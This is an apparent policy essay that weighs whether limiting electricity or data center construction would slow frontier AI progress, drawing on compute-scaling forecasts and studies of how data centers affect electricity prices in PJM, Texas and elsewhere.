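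A developer could still carry out its next big training run after a very deep cut to its computing. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the final runs behind OpenAI's released models took 9.6 percent of the about $5 billion it spent on R&D compute in 2024. The share was 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and other research. If a developer cut those experiments to save the final run, its progress would suffer a model or two later, because it would have fewer tested ideas to use.

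Anthropic has a strong reason to protect research when compute is short. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as a plan built around AI that improves AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. But customers pay for much of the research. Anthropic took in $4.5 billion in revenue in 2025 on $2.7 billion of compute for customers, so each dollar of compute moved from customers to research would have cost about $1.67 in revenue. It could absorb that loss for a while, since it had $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's account.

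Developers can also ration compute by raising prices. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla found that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI's new pricing tiers highlight compute bottleneck*, connects OpenAI's new prices to a shortage of compute. Higher prices reduce use and bring in money for research.

Frontier developers can also take compute from other companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The five largest frontier developers together used about 3.5 times as much as OpenAI, so others used perhaps half or more of the total. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Patel (2026) expects those two developers to outbid everyone else because they earn more from each chip. If that's right, a general shortage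 of compute would first hit smaller AI companies and ordinary business users.

### From compute to capability

Some shortages will be so large that developers cannot protect research from them. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates the effect of such shortages on AI capability, measured by the time horizon, a metric from the research organization METR. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

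The first equation links the time horizon, Y, to training compute, C:

Y = F(A × C)

A is algorithmic efficiency. If A doubles, a developer can train an equally good model with half the compute. F is a function that has to be estimated from data.

The second equation describes how A improves:

rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute used for experiments. A larger λ means that extra experiments speed up progress more, and a larger β means that new ideas get harder to find faster. Dividing both sides by A gives its growth rate, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. When E grows steadily, A settles at the pace where the top and bottom of that fraction grow equally fast. If A grew any faster, the bottom would outrun the top and growth would slow down again. So in the long run:

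growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

The last step uses history. Compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates, which in this model can only happen if a 1 percent rise in A × C always lengthens the time horizon by the same percentage, γ. If training and experiments keep their shares of total compute:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Everything in front of the growth of compute is a constant, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon.

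Suppose compute grows fourfold a year, about OpenAI's recent pace, and algorithms become 3.5 times as efficient, which is Whitfill and colleagues' estimate. Their product, A × C, then grows 14-fold a year. If the growth rate of compute halves, so that compute doubles each year instead of quadrupling, algorithmic efficiency grows 1.9-fold, A × C grows 3.7-fold, and the time horizon doubles every 14 months instead of every seven. Slower growth in compute therefore slows AI progress in two ways, by limiting the size of training runs and the discovery of better methods.

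### The test and the forecast

Whitfill and colleagues tested the first equation on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family use the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute, so any difference within a family should come from C alone. Their 30 data points, each a model's result on one benchmark, cover about four orders of magnitude of compute. If the theory holds, the points should form parallel straight lines on a logarithmic chart.

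A single slope fits the lines fairly well, explaining about 91 percent of the variation left after allowing for differences between model families and benchmarks. The lines flatten somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained its largest Llama model on no more data than its smallest. Correcting for that raised the figure to 95 percent.

The evidence is still thin. It comes from two families, and the team inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks. The two quantities tested both rose steadily for six years, so the data can't show what would have happened if one of them had slowed. The test also doesn't cover the second equation, which links experiments to better algorithms, even though a shortage would mainly reduce experiments at a developer that protects its final training runs.

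Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. In the forecast, AI completes month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029, as on the old trend. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the time before them falls in the years of slow growth. The slowdown in this forecast comes from OpenAI's budget, but in the model, a limit on power that slowed compute growth as much would cause the same delay.

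The model assumes that only experimental compute improves algorithms, so it rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI takes over AI research and improves algorithms without needing more compute, each improvement speeding up the next. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add researchers' labor as a second input. If labor and compute mattered equally to algorithmic progress and had been growing at the same rate, halving only the growth of compute would slow the time horizon's growth by about 38 percent instead of 50. But AI systems doing research would need chips too, so a shortage would also limit how many of them could work.

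### What has happened since

Growth in computing power has not slowed yet. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and that the company committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times its 2025 budget. The forecast of delayed progress hardly differs from the old trend before 2028, so time horizons measured in 2026 can't confirm or refute the delay, though they could show that progress is faster than both.

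GPT-5 is hard to reconcile with the first equation. Epoch AI found that OpenAI had previously used about 100 times more training compute for each new generation, but trained GPT-5 with less than GPT-4.5. This is consistent with the equation only if algorithms improved enough to make up the difference. They may have, since OpenAI's total R&D compute was still growing and most of it went to experiments. For someone designing a limit, the size of the largest training run is therefore a poor measure of whether the frontier has slowed.

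### Stopping growth in 2027 or in 2029

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) presents a model from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Like the earlier work it builds on, the model multiplies training compute by software efficiency and lets AI do a growing share of the research. Its main milestone is the automated coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work.

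In early 2026, during a discussion of the Sanders bill, one of the model's developers calculated what would happen if compute for training and experiments stopped growing. The developer used an unreleased version of the model with the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters.

| When compute stops growing | Automated coder arrives | Time from there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
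| Never | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | over 5 years |

Freezing computing growth at the start of 2027 instead of 2029 lengthens the delay from about one year to about nine, mainly because developers keep everything they have when the freeze begins. Their experimental compute is growing about threefold a year, and in the model this slows to twofold by 2030. By the start of 2029 they would have roughly six to nine times as much as at the start of 2027. They would also have made two more years of discoveries, leaving about 1.2 years of normal progress to make instead of 3.2.

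The effect of a freeze also builds up slowly, because researchers keep the compute they have and lose only the additions they would have received later. The developer estimated that growth in experimental compute accounts for about 70 percent of the growth in research effort, with human labor supplying the rest. A freeze would therefore eventually cut software progress to about 30 percent of its normal pace, with an average of about half over the first 12 years. Training runs, whose growth supplies roughly half of all progress, would also stop growing, so total progress would run at about a quarter of its normal speed. This matches the model's result for 2027, in which three years of work take twelve.

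Any limit adopted now is unlikely to cause the nine-year delay, for two reasons. Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder has since moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, so a freeze in 2027 would come much closer to that date. And a construction ban that exempted sites already under way would barely affect compute for about two years. The effect of such a ban, adopted nationally in early 2027, would therefore be closer to the 2029 row of the table, and the automated coder would perhaps arrive before the ban had much effect. Even then, getting from the automated coder to superintelligence would take about three times as long.

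These dates depend heavily on settings that the group based on interviews, surveys and judgment. The finding that an early freeze slows AI progress more than a late one depends less on those settings, because it holds in any model where research depends on the existing stock of compute.

### Half the compute, 71 percent of the speed

A limit might take away compute instead of stopping its growth. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, assumes that research speed rises with the square root of research compute:

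research speed ∝ (research compute)^0.5

A developer needs four times the compute to do research twice as fast. If it loses half its research compute, its research slows to √0.5, or 71 percent, of its previous speed, and a year's work takes about 17 months.

Nobody has measured that exponent at a frontier developer, and Gan chose its value for a scenario. The AI Futures Project's model settings imply a similar value, 0.4, at which ten times as much experimental compute produces about 2.5 times the research effort.

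| Research compute lost | Slowdown, exponent 0.5 | Slowdown, exponent 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 2% |
| 20% | 11% | 9% |
| 50% | 29% | 24% |
| 90% | 68% | 60% |

Research slows by less than compute falls because researchers drop their least promising experiments first. This weakens small limits the most. In the earlier invented example, other users lost 2 percent of their power, while AI had a net loss of 5 percent of its compute after accounting for better chips and growth abroad. If developers spread that loss evenly, research would slow by about 2.5 percent, close to the percentage of power that other users lost, even though the selectivity ratio for electricity was 10. If developers protected research, it might not slow at all.

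The square root gives the loss at a single moment, but the loss accumulates over several years because research that doesn't happen one year leaves less to build on the next.

### Would a one-year freeze cost only months?

Critics of the Sanders bill argue that a one-year freeze on data center construction might delay frontier AI by only months, because existing data centers would keep running and companies would put their money and staff into getting more out of them.

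The arithmetic supports them for a freeze that short. Combine Whitfill and colleagues' second equation with the square-root assumption (λ = 0.5), and suppose that compute was growing fourfold a year before it stopped. After t years without growth, algorithms improve at this fraction of their old rate:

1 / (1 + 0.69 × t)

During a compute freeze, algorithmic progress slows to 59 percent of its usual pace after one year and 22 percent after five. Over the first year, algorithms make about 76 percent of their usual progress. Training compute contributes nothing, so total progress is about 36 percent of a normal year's, and by the end of that year the frontier is roughly eight months behind where it would have been without the freeze.

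If compute then resumed its old growth from the lower level, the delay would still grow while algorithmic progress recovered, and in this model everything would end up a full year late. Longer freezes would cause much longer delays, since five years without compute growth would yield only about one year of normal progress. This is a larger slowdown than in the AI Futures result because the equation leaves out labor's contribution.

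"Only months" fairly describes the delay from a short pause, but it is a poor argument against a long one. It also overstates the delay from a real construction pause if the limit ends before the blocked sites would have opened.

### Better tools on the same chips

Another objection is that data centers matter less than they used to, because developers can improve an AI system without training a new model. They can write better software to let the model use a computer, give it clearer instructions, or split a task among several copies. These improvements are mostly text and ordinary code, so inspectors couldn't detect them by satellite.

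If a model solves a problem half the time and a program can reliably recognize a correct solution, the chance of getting one is 75 percent with two independent attempts and 87.5 percent with three. Repeated attempts with automatic checking suit software and mathematics because tests and proof checkers already exist.

But two attempts use twice as much computing as one. Many of these methods get better results by using more computing, and developers need still more to find out which methods work. A shortage would slow this work less than it slows training, since testing a set of instructions takes much less computing than training a model. The gains may also run out sooner. The first improvements to a new tool tend to be the largest, and some methods, such as large teams of AI agents, may need better models before they work reliably.

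A shortage of chips might make researchers more inventive. Researchers with plenty of chips often run a large experiment instead of thinking for another week, and with fewer chips they would look harder for efficient methods. That would offset some of the slowdown from a shortage, but probably not all of it. Compute is already expensive enough to reward efficiency, and if researchers could learn more each month by using less of it, they would be doing so now.

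Companies with little compute are imperfect evidence of how much a shortage slows progress, because they can learn from the leaders. A follower that knows which ideas worked can skip much of the exploration that took about 90 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute. That would explain why final training runs take a larger share of R&D compute at MiniMax than at OpenAI, though Denain and Wu point out that Z.ai doesn't fit. A shortage that affected every company would therefore slow the leader, which has nobody to copy, more than its followers.

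Better algorithms might eventually let a small cluster do what now takes a large data center. Limits on electricity, land or transmission would then do little to slow AI, so they can delay a given capability but can't rule it out.

### When the limit ends

After a pause, developers may recover much of the lost time by using the chips or money they saved. How much they recover depends on whether the pause stopped research or stopped the growth of compute.

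Gan's scenario has a pause on research while compute keeps doubling every six months. At full speed, the period from the automated coder to AI that dominates top human experts takes 18 months. With the square-root assumption, research capacity doubles every year, so the progress made between years a and b is proportional to 2^b − 2^a, apart from the help that better models give. If a developer pauses at the start for one year and then returns to its usual share of research, it finishes at year T, where:

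2^T − 2^1 = 2^1.5 − 2^0

T is about 1.94 years, or 23 months, including the 12-month pause. The work takes 11 months instead of 18, so the pause delays the result by only about five months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) finds a similar effect for a rival country that breaks an agreement. A rival that needs 12 months to catch up with the frozen frontier at the start of a pause needs only 5.7 months two years later.

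A limit on electricity or construction avoids the worst of this because it stops compute from piling up in working data centers, though something can still accumulate elsewhere. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) estimates that the new capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

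On those figures, a world with 1 unit of compute would add 2.3 units in the first year and about 5.8 in the second, reaching 9.1. Suppose a worldwide freeze blocks the first year's installations. If owners store the chips and install them all in the second year, compute still reaches 9.1, so the freeze has no lasting effect. If nobody makes the first year's chips but the factories expand as planned, compute reaches 6.8, about three or four months behind schedule. Compute stays a full year behind only if the freeze also stops chip makers from expanding.

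A complete rebound is unlikely. Chips lose value in storage, so most developers would order fewer of them, and memory factories would have less reason to expand. A developer would also need buildings and grid connections for two years' worth of chips, and the limit would have delayed those. Money holds its value better than chips do, and Anthropic's $131 billion would pay for about 3 GW of data centers at the IEA's prices, more than the 1.9 GW that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

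For people worried about AI risk, a rebound could do more harm than a short delay does good, because oversight would have to keep up with a sudden jump in capabilities. In Gan's model, a delay reduces the danger of training each more capable model only if safety research is done in the meantime. A developer that starts a year late could follow its original schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half, leaving the rest for safety work and customers, but a developer with competitors would be tempted to use all of it to catch up.

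A government could reduce the rebound by lifting the limit gradually, for example by capping how much new data center capacity can connect to the grid each year, as British Columbia does. Developers would then get their compute back over several years, no matter how many chips or how much money they had saved.

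## What do other users of electricity gain or lose?

A general electricity shortage raises bills for households, shops and factories because everyone competes for a smaller supply. A limit aimed only at data centers may lower other users' bills because it removes a competing buyer. But data centers also help pay for shared power lines, and losing that money can push bills up.

| Policy | Other users' bills | Who gains |
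|---|---|---|
| Less total supply | Rise | Owners of existing power plants |
| Tax on all electricity | Rise | Whoever receives the revenue |
| Fewer new transmission lines | Rise where cheap power can't get through | Power plants near cities |
| Limit on data centers where power is scarce | Fall, or rise less | Other electricity users |
| Limit on data centers where the grid has room | May rise slightly | Owners of existing data centers |

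### The cost of a general shortage

The economist Charles Hulten published a theorem in 1978 that gives a first estimate of what a shortage costs the whole economy:

percentage loss of output ≈ input's share × percentage cut

The share is total sales of the input divided by the country's output (GDP). The theorem covers small changes in an industry's productivity, but the same reasoning applies to a small loss of supply. In a competitive market, a business buys electricity until the last megawatt-hour adds only its price to the value of the business's output. Losing a few megawatt-hours therefore reduces the economy's output by roughly their price.

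EconomicDynamics' *Research Agenda* (2021) puts American electricity sales at about 3 percent of GDP. A 5 percent cut in supply would then cost 0.15 percent of GDP, or $45 billion a year in a $30 trillion economy.

Walmart's sales are about as large as the electricity industry's, so by this formula a shock to Walmart would do as much damage as an equal shock to the power supply. That can't be right for a large shock, because shoppers can go to other stores. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, traced the error to the formula's fixed share. When an input is hard to replace, its price rises faster than its use falls. Its share of spending grows, and each further unit lost costs more. A better estimate averages the two shares:

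loss ≈ ½ × (share before + share after) × cut

With this correction, their estimate of the damage from the oil shocks of the 1970s rose from 0.23 to 0.61 percent of world output.

A standard production function shows how the losses build up. Let s be electricity's share, e the fraction of the electricity that is left, and σ the economy's elasticity of substitution between electricity and everything else:

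output = [s × e^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − s)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The table uses a share of 3 percent and two illustrative values of σ.

| Cut in electricity | Loss by Hulten's formula | Loss if σ = 0.3 | Loss if σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.15% | 0.16% | 0.19% |
| 20% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| 30% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 5.8% |

Hulten's formula works well for a 5 percent cut in electricity supply but badly for a 30 percent cut. Even the small cut is an expensive way to slow AI. In the earlier worked example, it reduced AI's computing by 1.2 percent. On Epoch AI's figures, American AI data centers cost very roughly $180 billion a year to own and run, so that reduction amounts to about $2 billion of computing. The country would give up at least $45 billion of output to achieve it.

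### Germany's gas debate

These ideas were tested in Germany in 2022. Russia had supplied about half of Germany's gas before it invaded Ukraine, and German economists disagreed sharply about what losing that gas would cost. In *What if?* (2022), Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues used Baqaee and Farhi's approach to forecast that stopping Russian energy imports would cost 0.5 to 3 percent of GDP. The economist Tom Krebs put the first year's lost production at 3.2 to 8 percent. Chancellor Olaf Scholz called it irresponsible to rely on the more optimistic group's mathematical models.

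Russia itself cut off most of the gas that summer. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) found that German gas use had fallen by about 20 percent, with industry using 26 percent less and households 17 percent less, and that importers had found other suppliers for much of the rest. Energy-intensive factories cut production heavily, but total industrial output fell only slightly and the country had a mild recession. Moll and Schularick had worked on the optimistic forecast, so they were partly evaluating their own prediction, but the economy clearly did not collapse.

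An electricity shortage could be harder to manage than Germany's gas shortage. Germany had months to fill its gas stores, the winter was mild, and the government spent heavily to soften the price rise. Tankers can also deliver gas from another continent, while a grid short of power can import only what its lines can carry.

### When the power goes off

Production losses are larger when blackouts rather than prices ration electricity. *How Do Electricity Shortages Affect Industry?* (Allcott, Collard-Wexler and O'Connell, 2016) measured this in Indian manufacturing. The study used changes in hydroelectric output, which depends on water and not on how well factories are doing. Simply comparing states would be misleading, because a booming state has both busy factories and a strained grid.

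India's average reported shortage, about 7 percent of demand, reduced the average plant's revenue by 5 to 10 percent. Productivity fell by less, since a factory can keep its materials and use them when the power returns. Plants without generators suffered most. A small generator costs more per unit of power than a large one, so shortages hurt small firms more than large ones.

AI developers that build their own gas plants would have the same advantage over their neighbors in a blackout. Allcott and colleagues also calculated that contracts paying some customers to accept interruptions could greatly reduce the damage, because the customers who lose least would switch off first.

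### A new buyer on a full grid

Crampes and Estache (2026), in *On the predictability of the effects of data centers electricity demand shocks*, model the opposite case, in which supply stays the same and a large data center arrives. Existing users buy quantity q at a price of

price = a − b × q

Existing users would pay a for the first unit of electricity, and the price has to rise by b to make them give up one unit. Before the data center arrives, capacity exactly meets demand, and the price covers the cost of running a power plant (c) plus the cost of building it (r). If the data center then takes Q units and capacity stays fixed, existing users have to give up Q units, so the price rises by b × Q.

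Suppose existing users buy 100 TWh a year at $80 per megawatt-hour, with a demand elasticity of 0.3, and the data center takes 5 TWh of that. The price rises by about $13, so existing users pay $1.27 billion more for the 95 TWh they keep. They also lose 5 TWh that was worth about $33 million more to them than it cost. Nearly all of their loss goes to the owners of existing power plants, so a shortage can hurt bill-payers badly while barely reducing GDP.

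In the long run, new power plants add Q units of capacity, the price returns to c + r, and existing users buy as much as before. Crampes and Estache say this recovery happens only if the data center pays for the capacity it needs and doesn't have too much bargaining power.

They analyze the second condition as a negotiation. If a regulator fully protects existing users, the data center and the utility negotiate only over how to split the gains between themselves. If the regulator has to bargain too, existing users' share depends on its bargaining power. A strong regulator could win all the project's gains for existing users, and in the extreme case the data center and the utility would pay them to use electricity. Existing users would end up barely better off than with no deal if the regulator were powerless or corrupt. How badly a household or business would fare without a deal depends partly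 on whether it can afford to move away.

The model leaves out power lines, and the long run it describes may take a while to arrive. A data center can open within a couple of years, but Crampes and Estache note that new grid capacity can take two to four times as long. Limiting data centers during that gap would benefit existing users. Once a data center has paid for its own power plants, stopping it no longer lowers anyone else's bill.

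### How extra demand can lower bills

Much of an electricity bill pays for poles, wires and other equipment whose cost doesn't depend on how much power customers use. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $10 billion a year and sells 100 TWh a year. Its customers pay $100 per megawatt-hour for the fixed costs and $40 for the power itself, or $140 in total. A data center then buys another 10 TWh a year and needs new lines costing $0.5 billion a year. If everyone pays the same rate, the fixed part falls to about $95 and the total to about $135, a saving of 3 percent.

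If the new demand also raises the price of power from $40 to $50, the total rises to $145. Bills go up whenever the price of power rises by more than about $4.50.

*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* finds that the saving was the larger effect between 2015 and 2024. It estimates that 10 percent more data center capacity in an American state lowered residential prices by about 0.4 percent. Developers may choose states where they expect cheap power, which would make a simple comparison of states unreliable. The study therefore uses the length of interstate highway planned in each state in 1947 to predict data center capacity. Data centers tend to follow fiber-optic cables, which tend to follow highways, and the 1947 plans should otherwise have little connection to recent electricity prices after accounting for population and GDP.

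In one study, doubling a state's data center capacity lowered residential electricity prices by an estimated 3.5 percent, with a 95 percent range of 1.4 to 12.1 percent. By the study's calculation, data center growth from 2019 to 2024 cut the average household's rate by 6 percent. That is probably too high, because the estimated effect of doubling capacity is half as large when based on those years alone, which would make the saving a little under 3 percent. Simpler comparisons within states or regions showed almost no effect.

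Two of the study's three economists work at the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities largely fund. The economists do warn that the result could reverse when power plants are hard to build, or when utilities build for data centers that never open.

### The capacity price in PJM

PJM's capacity auctions, which pay power plants to be available, show how prices rise when supply can't keep up with demand. Every winning plant in an area gets the same price. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report by New Jersey's utility regulator, gives that price as $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year starting in 2024 and $325 for the one starting in 2028. For a customer with steady use, that adds about 0.1 cents per kilowatt-hour in the first year and 1.4 cents in the second. Households pay more per kilowatt-hour because their use peaks when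 the grid is busiest.

PJM's independent market monitor calculated what one auction would have cost without data centers. With them included, power plants' revenue was 82 percent higher, but the auction secured only 0.7 percent more capacity. Hardly any extra plants were available at any price, so the extra demand mostly raised what customers paid for plants they would have had anyway.

The monitor attributes $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion in charges over four auctions, or 46 percent, to data centers, Utility Dive reported. Their share in the latest auction was 38 percent. The $29.4 billion works out to about $110 a year for each of PJM's 66 million residents over the four years, although businesses, including the data centers themselves, pay part of it. The monitor estimates that a temporary price cap saved customers $13.1 billion in two auctions.

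Capacity is only one part of the cost of wholesale power. PJM's total wholesale costs for 2026 had reached $56.7 billion when Howland (2026) reported them in *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs so far*. The monitor attributed 9 percent of that total, or about $5 billion, to data centers.

High prices should attract new power plants, which is how existing users recover in Crampes and Estache's model, but so far this is happening slowly. The July 2026 auction drew only about 525 megawatts of new resources, while forecast demand had grown by roughly 2,000 megawatts. One reason, according to *AI for AI*, is that building another plant lowers the price a company's existing plants earn. Lahvis and colleagues add that each auction sets the price for only one year, and that by some estimates a new gas plant now costs about $3,000 per kilowatt, more than double the cost of plants due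 in 2026 and 2027.

A limit on new data centers could lower these prices fairly quickly, because PJM buys capacity for the demand it expects. The monitor traced 40 percent of the cost of the December 2025 auction to data centers due to open in 2027 and 2028. A pause would prevent only part of that cost, since many of those sites are already under construction.

Bill-payers could also get relief without slowing AI. The monitor wants data centers to supply their own power or buy capacity in separate auctions, under 15-year contracts. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut* (Howland, 2026) reports that in November, the monitor and ratepayer advocates from several states urged PJM to postpone the next auction until the forecast excludes data centers. Seven technology companies promised at the White House in March to protect other customers from higher prices, but Joseph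 Bowring, who heads the monitoring firm, says they can't keep that promise under PJM's current rules.

### Texas and upstate New York

Texas has no capacity auction, but data centers can still raise the price of power there. In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) simulated the state's grid in 2030 with 371 announced data centers that together draw 38.9 GW. In the simulation, household costs rose by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour from May to October, or about $16 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours.

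Higher wholesale prices caused 68 percent of the increase, and the cost of new transmission lines caused the rest. A data center that pays its full share of that cost would therefore still raise its neighbors' bills. Exempting data centers from sharing that cost brought the increase to 1.87 cents, while letting developers build gas plants beside the data centers cut it to 0.92 cents.

In the simulation, blocking new transmission lines also raised the investment needed to serve the data centers from $4.5 billion to $16.7 billion a year when new gas plants could be built only where gas plants already stood. A government that blocked the lines but let the data centers connect would leave customers with a much more expensive grid.

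These results are for one assumed future, and many of the announced projects may never open. With half the planned capacity, the wholesale part of the increase falls from 1.12 to 0.71 cents. The total increase ranges from 1.28 to 2.26 cents, depending on the weather.

Benetton, Compiani and Morse studied a computing boom in *When Cryptomining Comes to Town*. Cryptocurrency miners in upstate New York used more power when the bitcoin price was high. Local households didn't influence that price, so the economists could use it to separate the miners' effect from other causes. They estimate that mining cost households an extra $204 million a year and small businesses $92 million. In China, where the government fixed electricity prices, wages and investment suffered in cities that attracted miners, which suggests that other businesses ran short of power.

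### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree mostly because they examine different grids at different times. The highway study covers years when most states had power to spare, and its data end in 2024, before PJM's capacity price jumped. Zhou and colleagues simulate a very large increase in demand by 2030, which raises the wholesale price by about $11 per megawatt-hour. That is more than twice the increase that eliminated the saving in the hypothetical utility example.

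Comparing states can also hide costs that cross state lines. If data centers in Virginia raise the capacity price in New Jersey, New Jersey appears in the data as a state with few data centers and rising bills, which makes data centers look harmless or even helpful. The highway study checked for effects on neighboring states and found a small price increase, but the test was too weak to be conclusive.

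Analysts disagree about what caused the price increase, even for the same auction. By the market monitor's figures, data centers caused about three-quarters of the increase from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion. Depp cites an analysis, funded by the data center industry, in which the consulting firm E3 attributes roughly half of the price increase to growing peak demand and the rest to plant closures, supply problems and market rules. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, blame PJM's modeling errors for $12 billion of costs between 2025 and 2027.

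These claims can overlap. In a market this tight, a small change in demand, supply or the rules changes the price a lot, so removing any one of several causes could have prevented much of the increase. The shares attributed to those causes can therefore add up to more than 100 percent. The monitor's calculation is the most useful for someone considering a limit because it estimates what would happen without the data centers.

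### The cost of slower AI

A limit that works would lower other people's electricity bills, but it would also leave less AI available, and customers would pay more for it.

Suppose a limit removes a tenth of the United States' $180 billion a year of AI computing, and customers still spend the same total. The price of computing then rises by 11 percent. Customers lose about $19 billion a year, of which $18 billion goes to the owners of data centers already running. The remaining $1 billion is the net loss to the economy, if the money, workers and materials saved are equally useful elsewhere. Existing data center owners would profit from a pause, much as power plant owners profit from an electricity shortage.

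This estimate leaves out what people lose when better models arrive late. If a new model would have helped researchers find a treatment sooner, patients wait longer for that treatment. Nobody has a reliable figure for such losses, and people worried about AI risk would count some of the delay as a benefit.

Places that turn data centers away also lose investment and taxes, as Depp points out. A 1 GW site costs $40 billion or more, so a 1 percent property tax on its full value would raise $400 million a year. The actual sum is often smaller because governments offer tax breaks and computers lose value quickly. Most of the investment goes to chips and servers made elsewhere, so the local economy receives much less than $40 billion.

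Suppliers lose orders too. GE Vernova, for example, is investing nearly $166 million in factories in western Pennsylvania that make electrical and gas turbine equipment. In a general shortage, by contrast, job losses would spread to industries that depend on cheap power, such as aluminum smelting.

### Rich and poor, buyers and sellers

Higher electricity prices take a larger share of income from poor households. If the Texas increase lasted all year, a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $197 more, or 0.7 percent of an income of $30,000. For a household that earned $200,000 and used 50 percent more electricity, the increase would be 0.15 percent of income. The gains from high power prices go to the owners of power plants, who are richer on average.

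A government that taxed electricity could return the money in equal payments to every household, which would leave many poorer ones better off. In a shortage, the extra money goes to power plants as profit, so the government can't return it to households unless it taxes those profits. A successful limit on data centers in a region short of power would help poorer households most, relative to their income.

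Local rules determine how quickly these changes affect customers' bills. New Jersey relies on PJM's markets for its power. Average bills there rose by 17 to 20 percent in 2025, partly because customers are directly exposed to the capacity price. In Texas, a household on a fixed-price contract pays nothing extra until it renews.

Georgia's regulators approved a plan expected to save a typical household about $50 a year, largely because of payments from new large customers. In Louisiana, the utility Entergy projects that serving a Meta campus will benefit its other customers by $2.65 billion over 20 years. Both forecasts depend on the data centers staying long enough to pay for what the utilities build. If they are correct, a limit on data centers would raise bills in those states.

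The people who decide whether to allow a data center often bear little of its effect on electricity bills. A county in Virginia that approves one collects the property tax, while customers in 13 states and the District of Columbia share the higher capacity price. If the county refuses, it gives up all of the tax and its residents get only a small part of the saving.

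## Would a control aimed at AI itself be more selective?

A tax or limit on AI computing would harm other electricity users far less than a general limit on power with the same effect on AI. This follows from the targeting principle in public economics, which holds that a policy is most efficient when it acts directly on the harmful activity. *Should We Tax Trade?* (Costinot and Werning, 2026) compares using an indirect tool to "acupuncture with a fork." The principle matters here only to a government that has decided some AI development is harmful, which many people dispute.

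### The cost of missing the target

If a factory pollutes a river, the government can tax either the pollution or the factory's product. Both taxes give the owner a reason to sell less, but only the tax on pollution also gives the owner a reason to clean up the process. Fullerton, Hong and Metcalf (2001), in *A Tax on Output of the Polluting Industry*, modeled both taxes and calculated that a small first tax on emissions does more than twice as much good as a small first tax on output.

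Costinot and Werning give a formula for the best tax on an indirect target. They apply it to tariffs, but the logic is general:

best indirect tax = (harm per unit − direct tax) × change in the harmful activity per unit of the taxed good

If a direct tax already equals the harm, the bracket is zero and there is no reason for an indirect tax.

A tax on electricity misses AI in a similar way, because data center operators can respond partly by saving power instead of computing less.

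### When an indirect tool is the best available

Governments often can't directly control what they want to limit. For example, measuring every car's exhaust would be very expensive, so they tax gasoline instead. *Tax and Subsidy Combinations for the Control of Car Pollution* (Fullerton and West, 2010) tested how well this works by matching 1,261 American drivers and their cars to Californian emissions data. A gasoline tax alone achieved 62 percent of the benefit of an ideal tax on emissions. The best combination of taxes on gasoline, engine size and the car's age achieved 71 percent.

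A gasoline tax targets pollution well because almost everyone who buys gasoline burns it in an engine that pollutes. Limiting electricity would target AI less well because most people who buy electricity don't use it to run AI.

Costinot and Werning add that trade policy can be the direct tool when the harm happens abroad, where a government can't tax it. By that reasoning, a government worried about foreign AI would do better to control chip exports than to limit power at home.

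### One tax for harmful and harmless users

Diamond (1973), in *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing*, worked out the best single tax on a good when some users do more harm with it than others:

best tax = sum of (harm × response) ÷ sum of responses

Here "harm" is the damage a user does to others per unit used, and "response" is the number of units that user gives up when the price rises by one dollar. The best tax is the average of the users' harms, weighted by each user's response.

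The formula gives the tax at which the harm avoided by a small increase equals the loss it causes. The harm avoided is each user's harm per unit times the number of units that user gives up, added across all users. The loss on each unit given up equals the tax, because the unit was worth that much more to the buyer than it cost to produce.

In the earlier worked example, AI accounted for about 1 percent of the fall in electricity use when the price rose. If other users' electricity does no comparable harm, the best tax on all electricity is therefore about 1 percent of the harm from each unit AI uses. If a government put that harm at $1,000 per megawatt-hour, the best tax would be about $11 per megawatt-hour, which would raise the cost of AI computing by less than 1 percent. If operators couldn't save power and ε were 1, a tax of $1,000 per megawatt-hour on AI's electricity alone would raise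 that cost by more than 80 percent and cut purchases of AI computing by almost half.

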